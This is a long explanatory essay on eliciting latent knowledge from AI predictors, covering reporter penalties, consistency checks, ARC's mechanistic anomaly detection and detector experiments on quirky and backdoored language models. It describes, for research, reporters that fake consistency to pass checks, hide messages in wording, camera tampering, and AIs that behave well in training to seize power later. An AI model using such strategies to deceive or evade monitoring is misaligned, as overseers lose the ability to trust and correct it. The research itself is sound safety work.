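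If the predictor is easy to describe, the trick incurs only a small penalty. With a predictor of complexity 50, the memorizing reporter's penalty is 50 − 50 + 200 = 200. The translator's is at least 300, because its own complexity is 300 and L(P) − L(P*) can't be negative.

A predictor can have a vast number of nodes and still be easy to describe if it applies the same few rules everywhere. A simulation of physics applies the same laws to every atom, and the Game of Life predictor applies three rules to every cell. In both cases, the predictor can have a short description while translation needs a long one. But the predictor must also encode which starting conditions are likely. For a room with people in it, this includes all its information about human psychology, which is not simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they do not consider the question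 settled.

The formula also has practical weaknesses. A reporter could lower its penalty by making the search for P* difficult, so that the search stops at a needlessly complex alternative. A predictor that always predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen is also a problem, because it is very simple and almost any reporter gives plausible answers about its videos. To exclude it, C would have to test how answers about different events fit together, as well as judge each answer on its own.

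### Rewarding informative answers

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000. Many of the proposals rewarded or penalized an additional property of the reporter.

One idea was to reward reporters for answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's latent state changes. A translator can answer differently for two identical videos if one is a forgery, but a simulator has to give the same answers for both.

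A reporter can earn this reward by using the latent state as a random seed. It estimates which events a person would consider possible after seeing the video and how likely each one is, then uses the seed to pick one. If a person would think there was a 1% chance that the diamond had gone, the reporter answers that it has gone about one time in a hundred. Its answers change with the latent state, but the changes are unrelated to what happened. On training questions, people are certain, so the reporter has only one possibility to pick and answers correctly. This random version is much simpler and faster than translating whenever simulating a human is.

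Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that are useful to a second AI, such as answers that help it guess the predictor's internal values. Arbitrary answers would be hard for the second AI to use, particularly if it has little computing power. But the reporter could encode hidden messages in its wording. For example, "The diamond is on the pedestal" might stand for 1 and "On the pedestal is the diamond" for 0. Restricting the reporter to a few fixed answers prevents this, and requiring its answers to be consistent with each other makes them harder to invent.

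Even then, the reporter could send messages through facts that can't be determined from the video. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the extreme example of what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers could leave out a question like that, but when tampering is possible, many relevant facts can't be determined from the video, including whether anyone has tampered. ARC acknowledges that hiding messages this way may not always be computationally feasible. It awarded prizes to the more careful versions because defeating them required the further pessimistic assumption that it would be feasible.

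### What training tends to find

Training favors some functions over others even when designers add no penalty. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, attribute much of the success of deep networks to a strong bias toward simple functions. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. An earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), describes the main experiments in detail.

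The networks had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output, also 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers measured a function's complexity K by how well its list compresses. They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed. The probability P of a particular function f followed a rule of the form

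P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. The upper limit on a function's probability thus falls exponentially as its complexity rises.

To find out whether the bias affects learning, the researchers trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random gives test results no better than chance. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. Starting training from more widely spread weights weakened the bias, and these networks generalized significantly worse on simple functions. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex functions.

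Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional unit of complexity, so this bias was still too weak, and a network with too weak a bias usually learns one of the many complicated functions that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on small images, though those networks were too large for the same calculations. They expect networks to have other biases too, some of which may come from the training procedure.

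The result gives a prior over explanations that predict different outputs. For the network that forecasts video frames after training only on quiet nights, copying the last frame forward is probably a simpler function than tracking objects, so someone who knows about the bias should give the copying explanation more weight. This is a prediction about what training found in a particular network, and it doesn't require simple explanations to be true in general.

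The bias toward simple functions doesn't provide a prior over explanations that predict the same outputs. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity K of the list of outputs, so two mechanisms that produce the same list have the same K. The many circuits in the XOR networks all compute one function, so the bias can't show which of them the network uses. It also can't distinguish between accounts of what the SmartVault's predictor represents. It can distinguish between reporters, because the translator and the simulator give different answers on some inputs, but it favors whichever is simpler, which is the simulator in the Game of Life with large objects. The effect of a deliberate penalty also depends on the network, since weight decay can favor different rules at different depths.

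A bias toward simple functions doesn't guarantee good generalization either. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which studies the kind of gradient descent used to train most networks, points out that the bias helps only if simple functions also describe the data. It adds that philosophers still dispute what justifies Occam's razor.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to difficult problems. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a very simple network that seems to solve it is probably using a superficial feature of the data that will be missing from other data. The study uses small networks to detect such shortcuts in a dataset. By the same reasoning, designers should be suspicious of a tiny reporter that answers every training question correctly, because the questions may be easy enough to answer without translation.

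### Separating preferences from errors

A result about human preferences shows that preferring simpler explanations can fail even when the evidence about behavior is complete. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person wants. Because people make systematic mistakes, the observer has to infer both a *reward function* R, which gives how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if applying p to R gives the person's actual behavior, π.

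Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce π regardless. Simplicity might seem to solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, but they find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
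- The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always chooses the highest immediate reward. The person never makes a mistake.
- The reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always chooses the lowest immediate reward. The person always does the worst possible thing.

The proof starts from the simplest pair that fits. A short program can apply that pair's planner to its reward function to produce π, and another short program can construct each of the absurd pairs from π. So none of the absurd pairs can be much more complex than the simplest pair.

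The same kind of argument shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we replace the reward function R with −R, and the planner p with one that reverses the sign of the reward before doing what p does, the behavior stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. For example, someone who takes an umbrella when it rains may want to stay dry and choose sensibly, or may want to get wet and choose badly.

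The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol. The theorem therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out the steps above. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases involve a great deal of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the argument about opposite reward functions still holds.

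One objection is that similar reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, since a program could store the initial conditions as part of the laws and be hardly any longer. If simplicity nevertheless helps physicists make this separation, the reasoning may be flawed. A defender could reply that the separation hardly matters for prediction, but helping a person requires knowing which part of their behavior reflects their wishes.

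The parallel with reporters is closest for the human labels. A person's answer about the vault depends both on what happened and on how they judge it, including any mistakes. A reporter can predict the answers without separating the two, and a preference for short descriptions doesn't force it to separate them. As with the reversed reward function, a high internal value could mean either "the diamond is present" or "the diamond is absent", with a reporter that interprets it accordingly.

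But the designers of a reporter have more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who sees only behavior and has no cases in which the person's true wishes are known. The designers have labeled cases, which rule out the reversed reading because the reporter would get the easy questions wrong. They can also examine the network's internal values and intervene on them. So the theorem leaves open that simplicity could favor the translator, though it does show that a short account of how two hidden parts combine may divide them in the wrong place.

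Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's wishes must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People cannot get these assumptions from observation alone.

### Why translation might still come naturally

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary training would produce a translator. To predict well, the predictor already has to work out what is happening, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to describe this in human terms. Their counterexamples show that each penalty could fail for some conceivable predictor, but designers of an actual system need a penalty that works for the predictor they have.

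Penalizing a reporter for being compatible with many predictors seems especially promising when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which Christiano and colleagues take to be the typical case. Memorizing the predictor would then make the reporter much more complex. They say several of their techniques overcome the simplest version of the counterexample, and they are no longer sure that any fundamental obstacle remains. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

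The probes that Mallen and Belrose trained on easy questions offer some experimental support, since they worked fairly well despite being much too simple to contain a model of a person. Limiting a reporter's size prevents it from building its own human simulator, but it could still use one inside the network, much as the probes trained on Bob's labels read Bob's opinions.

Many machine learning researchers expect honesty to persist once training has established it, because preserving it takes a smaller update than abandoning it. One of the prizewinning proposals would apply this idea by training a series of gradually more powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalizing the difference between each reporter and the one before it. For the first, simplest predictor, translation may well be the easiest way to answer. After that, adjusting the translator should take less change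 than replacing it with a simulator.

The method could fail if a predictor develops a second way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracks individual cells might also start to track whole objects and average the two forecasts. At first the new forecasts might have little weight in the average, so the predictor's outputs would change gradually, but the translator would suddenly need a complete second dictionary. If a simulator of a human would add less complexity than that dictionary, training may keep the old dictionary and use the simulator for the new part. The reporter would then translate or simulate depending on how the predictor stored the information.

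Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters for an actual system. They would vary the balance between speed and complexity across these reporters, but give the compatibility term and the reporter's complexity equal weight, because the compatibility term credits the reporter for the complexity it shares with the predictor.

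## Testing whether answers are consistent, and for what reason

The penalties described so far depend on how a reporter works out its answers. Designers could also run the predictor on many inputs, collect the reporter's answers and check whether they are consistent. A human simulator handles each input separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing, so its answers taken together may not fit any sensible account of the vault.

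Christiano and colleagues describe a simple case in which two plans both involve tampering and have almost the same actions and predicted video, but a person would notice the tampering in only one. If the reporter describes tampering in that plan but not in the other, it is probably simulating a person.

### A correlation that only the simulator produces

Other patterns appear only in the statistics. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops her. The diamond looks safe on the predicted video if the vault stops her, tampers with the camera, or does both. Across a broad range of plans, each of these has a 1% chance.

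Some plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as reading one location in the computer's memory over and over. This can corrupt nearby memory, which is a step toward corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned about this effect. A person can notice X but doesn't know that it matters. For plans with property X, the two therefore assign different probabilities:

| Event, given X | Predictor | Human |
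|---|---|---|
| The vault tampers with the camera | 49% | 1% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 1% |
| The diamond looks safe | About 50% | About 2% |

We assume for simplicity that tampering and a successful defense are independent. The direct translator passes on the predictor's probabilities, so it assigns a probability of 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%, to both happening.

The simulator starts from the predicted video. If the diamond is missing, a person concludes that neither event happened. If the diamond is there, the person has to explain something that had only a 2% chance. Tampering and a successful defense seemed equally likely beforehand, so each now gets about 50%, and both together get 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.02, or 0.5%. But the diamond looks safe in only half of the plans with property X. Over all of these plans, the simulator's probabilities are therefore

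tampering: 0.5 × 50% = 25%

diamond safe: 0.5 × 50% = 25%

both: 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.25%

Christiano and colleagues give the last figure as 0.5%, apparently without multiplying by one half, the share of plans in which the diamond looks safe. The correction doesn't affect their argument, because a simulator that treated the events as independent would give both together a chance of 25% × 25%, or about 6%, which is far more than either the printed or the corrected figure.

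| What happens, given X | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, and the diamond is safe | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Tampering, and the diamond is gone | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| No tampering, and the diamond is safe | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| No tampering, and the diamond is gone | 50.5% | 50.5% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety almost never occur together, although each occurs in a quarter of the plans. The covariance, which is the chance of both events minus the product of their separate chances, measures this. Let t and s be the chances that the human gives to tampering and to a safe diamond, h the chance that the human gives to the diamond looking safe, and a the chance that the predictor gives to it. If the human treats the two events as independent, then

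simulator's covariance = a × (ts / h²) × (h − a)

The sign of the covariance depends only on h − a. The covariance is zero if the human forecasts the video as well as the predictor does, negative if the human underestimates how often the diamond will look safe, and positive if the human overestimates it. Here it is about −0.06, while the translator's is zero.

In a real vault the two events might not be independent, because the vault might have the resources for only one. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's whenever the human underestimates how often the diamond will look safe.

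A training penalty could use this difference. A program would sample many plans and ask the reporter four questions about each: whether the plan has property X, whether there is tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. From the answers, the program would determine whether people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, and therefore which direction a simulator's correlation would take. It would then penalize correlations in that direction. The program would not need correct labels for the individual plans.

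### A reporter that fakes consistency

A bad reporter can pass this check by adjusting its answers. It starts with the human simulator's probabilities and looks for a property of the current plan that would lead a simulator to link two events, such as tampering and safety. It works out the direction of the link and shifts its answers the other way, without changing what they imply about the video. It repeats this for other pairs of events until the lower consistency penalty outweighs the extra errors on the training questions.

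Most of this work depends only on the human's model of the world, so a large predictor doesn't make it slower. The exception is finding where the human's forecasts are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor on several plans with property X. Those runs would take a lot of computation, so a penalty on computation time might favor the translator.

Christiano and colleagues found a way for the reporter to avoid this much computation. Suppose the human's net has N nodes and the predictor's has 10¹² × N. The reporter could use an intermediate model with 2N nodes, assuming that any mistake this model finds in the human's forecasts is probably real. If running a model takes time proportional to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 0.0002% as long as one pass through the predictor's net.

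The faking reporter might look more consistent than the translator, because it can push correlations past zero in the direction the check rewards. The human's beliefs also contain errors, so an honest reporter will sometimes contradict them. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this rules out penalties based on consistency.

They suspect that some cheating strategy can pass any consistency check, since otherwise the check alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they say their argument is far from conclusive. If a test draws its inputs at random, a reporter that fakes its answers could have to prepare for an enormous number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might then be the easiest way to pass.

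### Why the answers are consistent

The translator and the simulator may both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. Objects usually stay where they are, and a good predictor must have some internal structure that reflects this. The translator's answers are consistent because they expose that structure. The simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits the video and a person's expectations. If designers could trace the reason for the consistency, they might be able to tell the two reporters apart even when the answers alone didn't distinguish them. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about this approach, though they admitted it was vague.

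On one view, a reason is a way to verify that a pattern holds. For example, a model might expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. The crudest way to verify this pattern is to run the whole model on many inputs and count how often it holds. There might be a much shorter way if one neuron represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes, another represents it at 11, and a large weight connects them.

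Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways to use reasons in training:

- Training could prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple reason. For the translator, the reason might consist of a few local connections like the one between the two neurons. For the simulator, it would have to explain the patterns in the video first and then show how a person's inferences turn them into consistent answers.
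- Training could prefer reasons that depend on facts about the predictor over reasons that depend on facts about the reporter. This is closest to the original intuition, but they don't know how to define it.
- Designers could treat the reason as evidence for the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter matches up the corresponding parts of their models.

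Bayes' rule shows how the last suggestion would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds of a correct match are 1 to a million, and that the reason found is ten million times as probable if the match is correct as if the reporter is random. The odds then rise to 10 to 1 in favor of the match. But if the reason includes a search that would make almost any answers consistent, that reason is about as probable whether or not the match is correct. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the consistency provides almost no evidence for the match.

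All three suggestions need a definition of "reason" that a program can apply, and Christiano and colleagues had none. They considered several candidates. A reason might be a chain of local relationships that together explain a larger one. It might concern which variables are independent once others are known. Or it might consist of the relationships that hold on every input, though the researchers expected few relevant relationships to be that general.

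### Checking whether the usual explanation still applies

By November 2022, ARC had shifted almost entirely to a form of this approach called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Here ARC starts from a regularity in the predictor's own output, such as predicted videos usually showing a diamond staying in place. This pattern is very specific because millions of pixels have to form a diamond, several cameras have to show it from matching angles, and its appearance has to stay constant over time.

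Researchers would look for the explanation of this regularity on training inputs that involve no tampering. When a new input also leads to a video of an undisturbed diamond, they would test whether the same explanation accounts for it. They would only be comparing one computation with others, so they would not need to translate the predictor's internal values into human concepts.

If a predictor simulates light and atoms, the picture stays the same on the training inputs because the arrangement of atoms doesn't change. When a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the arrangement does change, and the frames match only because the robber designed the fake to look right. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement.

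ARC's version of anomaly detection looks for inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, rather than inputs that are unusual in themselves. A plan that looks ordinary can trigger a rare mechanism, and the network may handle a strange-looking plan in its usual way.

Before deployment, people must assemble training inputs on which tampering is absent or extremely rare, find the explanation, set a limit on how much of the regularity may go unexplained, and decide what to do with flagged inputs. The test can't run until the new input arrives, but it doesn't require a correct label, and nobody has to anticipate that kind of input. In the SmartVault, the input is a proposed plan, so the test can run before the vault carries out the plan.

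The training inputs might contain a little undetected tampering, in which case the best explanation of the regularity would include tampering. ARC therefore sets a small number ε that is larger than the suspected share of bad reasons. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the regularity on the training inputs might be the complete set of good reasons. The test flags a new input if any such part fails to account for the regularity on that input.

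For example, suppose the diamond looks safe in training for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (95%), the vault stops a thief (4.9%), or the vault tampers with the camera (0.1%). Let ε be 1%, so an explanation must account for at least 99% of the cases. An explanation that leaves out tampering still accounts for 99.9%, so the test flags a new plan in which the diamond looks safe because of tampering. An explanation that leaves out the stopped thieves accounts for only 95.1%, so the test doesn't flag a plan that stops a thief.

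The method depends on what counts as a part of an explanation. Choosing parts has to resemble leaving terms out of a sum. If parts could be chosen case by case, there would always be one that accounted for nearly all the training inputs but not the new one, and the test would flag every new input.

### Objections about what the explanation covers

Ramana Kumar argued in a comment on ARC's proposal that the explanation of the training videos might also apply to a theft. The explanation concerns circuits in the predictor, and the predictor's concept of a persisting object might match the human concept only on familiar inputs. A robber could exploit the difference so that the usual circuits produce the usual picture even though the diamond is gone.

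Christiano replied that the method flags an input if any sufficiently complete part of the explanation fails to cover it, so it would still flag the theft if a broader explanation covered it, as long as a narrower one did not. He asked what would be happening in the vault in such a case, and which circuit would produce the picture both in training and during the theft. He suspected that nobody could construct a concrete example, but said that settling the matter would require a clearer notion of explanation.

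Kumar also suggested that the approach might be unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation of the picture still applies, and he thought these conditions directly conflicted. If "knowing" and "the usual explanation" are defined so that they can't occur together, the method can't fail. But only a working algorithm could show that the definitions describe anything in a real network.

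A program may also be unable to tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. Christiano gives an example from number theory. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. A computer can use this as a quick test for primes, but some composite numbers, such as 561, also pass for every x. They pass for a different reason, and other quick tests can show that they are composite. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them, but he couldn't say why an efficient way should always exist.

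### New reasons that are harmless

When the vault defends the diamond in a new way, the diamond looks safe for a new reason. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, the test may therefore flag a clever defense just as it flags tampering. ARC considers this a much more serious source of false alarms than rare variations of a familiar mechanism, which a smaller ε could handle.

ARC's suggested remedy is to add a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defense succeeds, the diamond stays in place and causes both the picture and the plate's reading. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the picture and the reading have no common cause that involves a safe diamond. The test would therefore look for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's output separately on the new input and leaves as much of their agreement as possible unexplained. If a clever defense kept the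 diamond safe, any such explanation would have to include the safe diamond, which also explains why the sensors agree. If a thief tampered with the sensors, the explanation could leave their agreement unexplained, and the test would flag the plan.

Vaniver, another commenter on ARC's proposal, thought that important cases would typically involve new reasons. For example, if no drug has cured a cancer before, nobody can ask whether a new drug cures it for the normal reason. Christiano answered that the patient can be healthy for a new reason, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy. He was less confident in this remedy than in the decision to start with the simpler case.

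A former ARC researcher doubts that any test based on examples can correctly separate tampering from harmless novelty, since even a thief with an unfamiliar kind of drill might trigger it. The researcher also describes a later idea for making this distinction, which is to remove parts of a plan and see what the predictor forecasts. If the vault is really defending the diamond, removing half of its actions might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. If the vault is faking the signals of two cameras, removing half of its actions might leave one showing the diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

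This idea has several weaknesses. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, so a program would need an efficient way to search them. A plan that pays someone else to tamper with both cameras might not split into halves. And if a thief attacks the cameras while the vault defends them, removing half of the defense would also make the cameras disagree, so the test would wrongly flag a plan that protects the cameras.

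### Heuristic arguments

Researchers need to define an explanation before they can run any of these tests. ARC's main candidate is the *heuristic argument*, which it set out in a paper called *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose a network's output is high when two neurons are both active, and each is active on 10% of inputs. Assuming independence, the estimate is that both are active on 1% of inputs. If someone then points out that both neurons depend on the same earlier value, and that the second is active on half of the inputs that activate the first, the estimate rises to 5%. Later observations can overturn a heuristic argument, unlike a proof, but it may apply to networks far too complex for proofs. For the vault, the argument would have to trace which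 internal values are correlated and how these correlations produce a stable picture.

Even after defining explanations, researchers would still have to find them. ARC calls this quite difficult and sees a good chance that it won't be possible. It takes some comfort that the known hard cases might defeat every other method too, because gradient descent might fail to find the translator in those cases even with correct labels.

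The former ARC researcher is more pessimistic, and worries more about the lack of any concrete picture of the algorithms than about the theoretical objections. ARC has often worked on an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted model solve the same tasks. An anomaly is then a case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. This definition is clear, but a program would still have to find the anomaly without running the slow model. One approach could be to match steps in one model with steps in the other, but the researcher doubts that such matches exist. For example, a strong chess program may choose the same move as an exhaustive search of all possible games, even though its internal values don't correspond to any part of that search.

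They also disagree about whether the method would catch an AI that behaves well in training so that it can seize power later. The former researcher worries that such an AI would behave well and seize power for the same reason, since each serves its long-term goal. In reply to a similar objection from Vikrant Varma, Christiano argued that such a model always answers the question "Should I tell the truth?" with "yes" during training. Part of the explanation could therefore replace that step with a constant "yes" and still account for all the training behavior. It would not account for the first lie, so the test would flag that lie. This reply works only if the decision is a separate step that researchers can replace, which depends on the network.

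### Experiments with planted mechanisms

Researchers can test simpler detectors on networks in which they have planted a second mechanism. ARC recommended starting with *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that make a trained network behave differently. Someone who plants a backdoor knows which inputs activate it, so they can easily grade a detector.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a closer parallel to the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They generated stories, questions about what happened in them, and a "measurement" for each question. The measurements came from a fallible rule, so some were false. The detector could learn from a trusted set of stories, whose measurements were known to be correct, and then had to pick out the false measurements in other stories.

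EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested anomaly detectors on Mallen and Belrose's quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a wrong rule when it names Bob. The group gave each detector only easy questions with Alice's name, then tested how well it separated Bob's prompts from Alice's on hard questions. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a Bob prompt gets a higher anomaly score than an Alice prompt. In the first version of the experiment, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 across all the sets of questions, and nearly 0.99 on those where the model had learned Bob's rule well.

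Those scores probably overstated how well the detector worked. Every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could score well just by flagging prompts without it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They trained the detector on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested it on prompts with the other twelve and with twelve of the Bob-like names. Scores fell or stayed the same on every set of questions but one.

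One of their simplest detectors computes the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the average of the trusted prompts, relative to how much the trusted prompts vary in that direction. If the trusted values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is at a distance of 3. With the new names, this detector averaged 0.82 on one model, Mistral 7B, and 0.74 on another, Llama 3.1 8B. (EleutherAI's earlier account of the Mistral experiment gives 0.87.)

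No detector worked on every task and model. The table shows the average AUROC over the detectors and the best one for each task.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
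| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Some of the low scores have causes other than weak detectors. Llama had not learned to treat Bob differently on the science questions or on whether one sentence follows from another, so there was little to detect. On the science questions, the correct answer was also "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so normal prompts looked unusual too. But Llama had learned Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly there. The best scores are also less useful than they look, because identifying the best detector requires labeled anomalies.

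The Mistral detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 where their answers would differ, so it was reacting to something other than wrong answers. This fits the aim of detecting unusual processing, but the detector may also have been reacting to how the model grouped the names. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors did well mainly where the activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts were already easy to separate linearly.

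### Looking at activations or at their effects

A detector that measures distances between activations is a poor match for ARC's idea because it doesn't test how the network produces its output. EleutherAI also tried detectors based on *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the network's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one of its components had a different value. These detectors treat a prompt as anomalous when the components have unusual effects on that preference.

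None of these methods consistently beat detectors that look only at activations, according to EleutherAI's summary, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, but they sometimes found anomalies the others missed. On Mistral, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a detector using attribution scored 0.96, while the same scoring rule applied to activations scored 0.51. Across tasks and layers, the scores of activation-based detectors were closely correlated (0.97 for one pair), but the correlation between an activation-based detector and one using attribution was only 0.60. Even so, simply combining activations and attributions didn't improve the average score.

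The best average on Mistral rose to 0.94 when a detector could examine the whole batch of unlabeled test prompts at once. Bob follows a single rule, so his prompts form a group that stands out in the batch. A detector guarding a vault would have no such group to compare if it had to catch the first forgery.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a different way to measure whether a network uses the same mechanism on two inputs, based on influence functions. These estimate how a small change in the training weight of one example would affect the network's output on another. If the outputs on a new input and on the trusted examples depend on the same parameters in similar ways, the network probably uses the same mechanism for both. The test requires the trained network and a set of trusted examples, but not the original training data.

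Johnston and colleagues conclude that detectors of the kind they tested may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 makes many errors. If the scores of normal and anomalous plans follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their peaks catches about 88% of the anomalies and flags about 12% of the normal plans. If one plan in 10,000 involves tampering, then in a million plans the detector would miss about 12 of the 100 cases of tampering and raise about 120,000 false alarms.

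The false alarms would be tolerable if the vault had plenty of other plans. The missed cases are more dangerous, because the search looks for plans with good videos and might select one of the 12. EleutherAI's experiments did not include a search for inputs that fool the detector.

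## Predicting behavior on unseen inputs from a network's internals

An anomaly detector can judge an input only after it arrives. Some researchers try to predict in advance how a network will treat a whole class of new inputs by examining its activations on familiar ones. When rival explanations predict different outputs for the new inputs, researchers can check the prediction later by running the network on those inputs.

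### Two rules for judging parentheses

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. For a string of n symbols, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols. Two rules fit the training data:

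counting rule: accept if o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: accept if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The shortest string on which the rules disagree is ")(".

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string found in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| ((() | Reject | Reject | Yes |
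| )( | Accept | Reject | No |

The training set contained 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols. Half satisfied both the counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses) and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither, so a network could classify them all correctly by following either rule. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds. The researchers then ran the networks on 1,000 separating strings, which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. A network that counts accepts all of these, whereas one that checks nesting rejects them all.

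The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads in each layer. They also differed in random seed and in the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every separating string. Only 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and three of those rejected them all, so most networks that tended to follow the nesting rule did so imperfectly.

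Depth strongly affected which rule a network learned. Of the 66 perfect counters, 61 had one layer, and no one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks tended toward nesting, while three-layer networks varied the most. Weight decay made networks of the same depth behave more alike, shifting one- and three-layer networks toward counting and two-layer networks toward nesting. The number of heads had no significant effect.

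The share of separating strings that a network rejected also depended on chance. In the most extreme cases, it changed by more than 90 percentage points when only the initial weights, or only the order of the training examples, changed.

### A third rule that appeared only on new strings

The researchers expected two groups of networks but found a third, made up of eighteen one-layer networks. These networks accepted separating strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected those that began with a closing parenthesis, which were about 55% of the separating strings.

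The networks cannot have followed this rule on familiar strings. It accepts every string it should but rejects only half of those it should, so their accuracy would have been about 75%. A researcher could therefore have worked out exactly how one of these networks classifies familiar strings and still have mispredicted how it classifies new ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early in training, and that the network learns to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Their evidence comes from the networks' behavior. Many one-layer networks seemed to follow the rule before they settled on counting. At the end of training, the rule remained only in networks trained without weight decay, where 18 of the 30 one-layer networks followed it. This fits earlier findings that weight decay helps remove mechanisms a network no longer needs.

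### Attention patterns that track nesting

To predict which rule a network follows, the researchers looked at how its heads distribute their attention once the network has read the whole string. They call a position a *violation* if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. In "())(", the running count of opening minus closing parentheses is 1, 0, −1 and 0, so only the third position is a violation. A network that checks nesting must detect any violations, whereas one that counts needs only the final difference.

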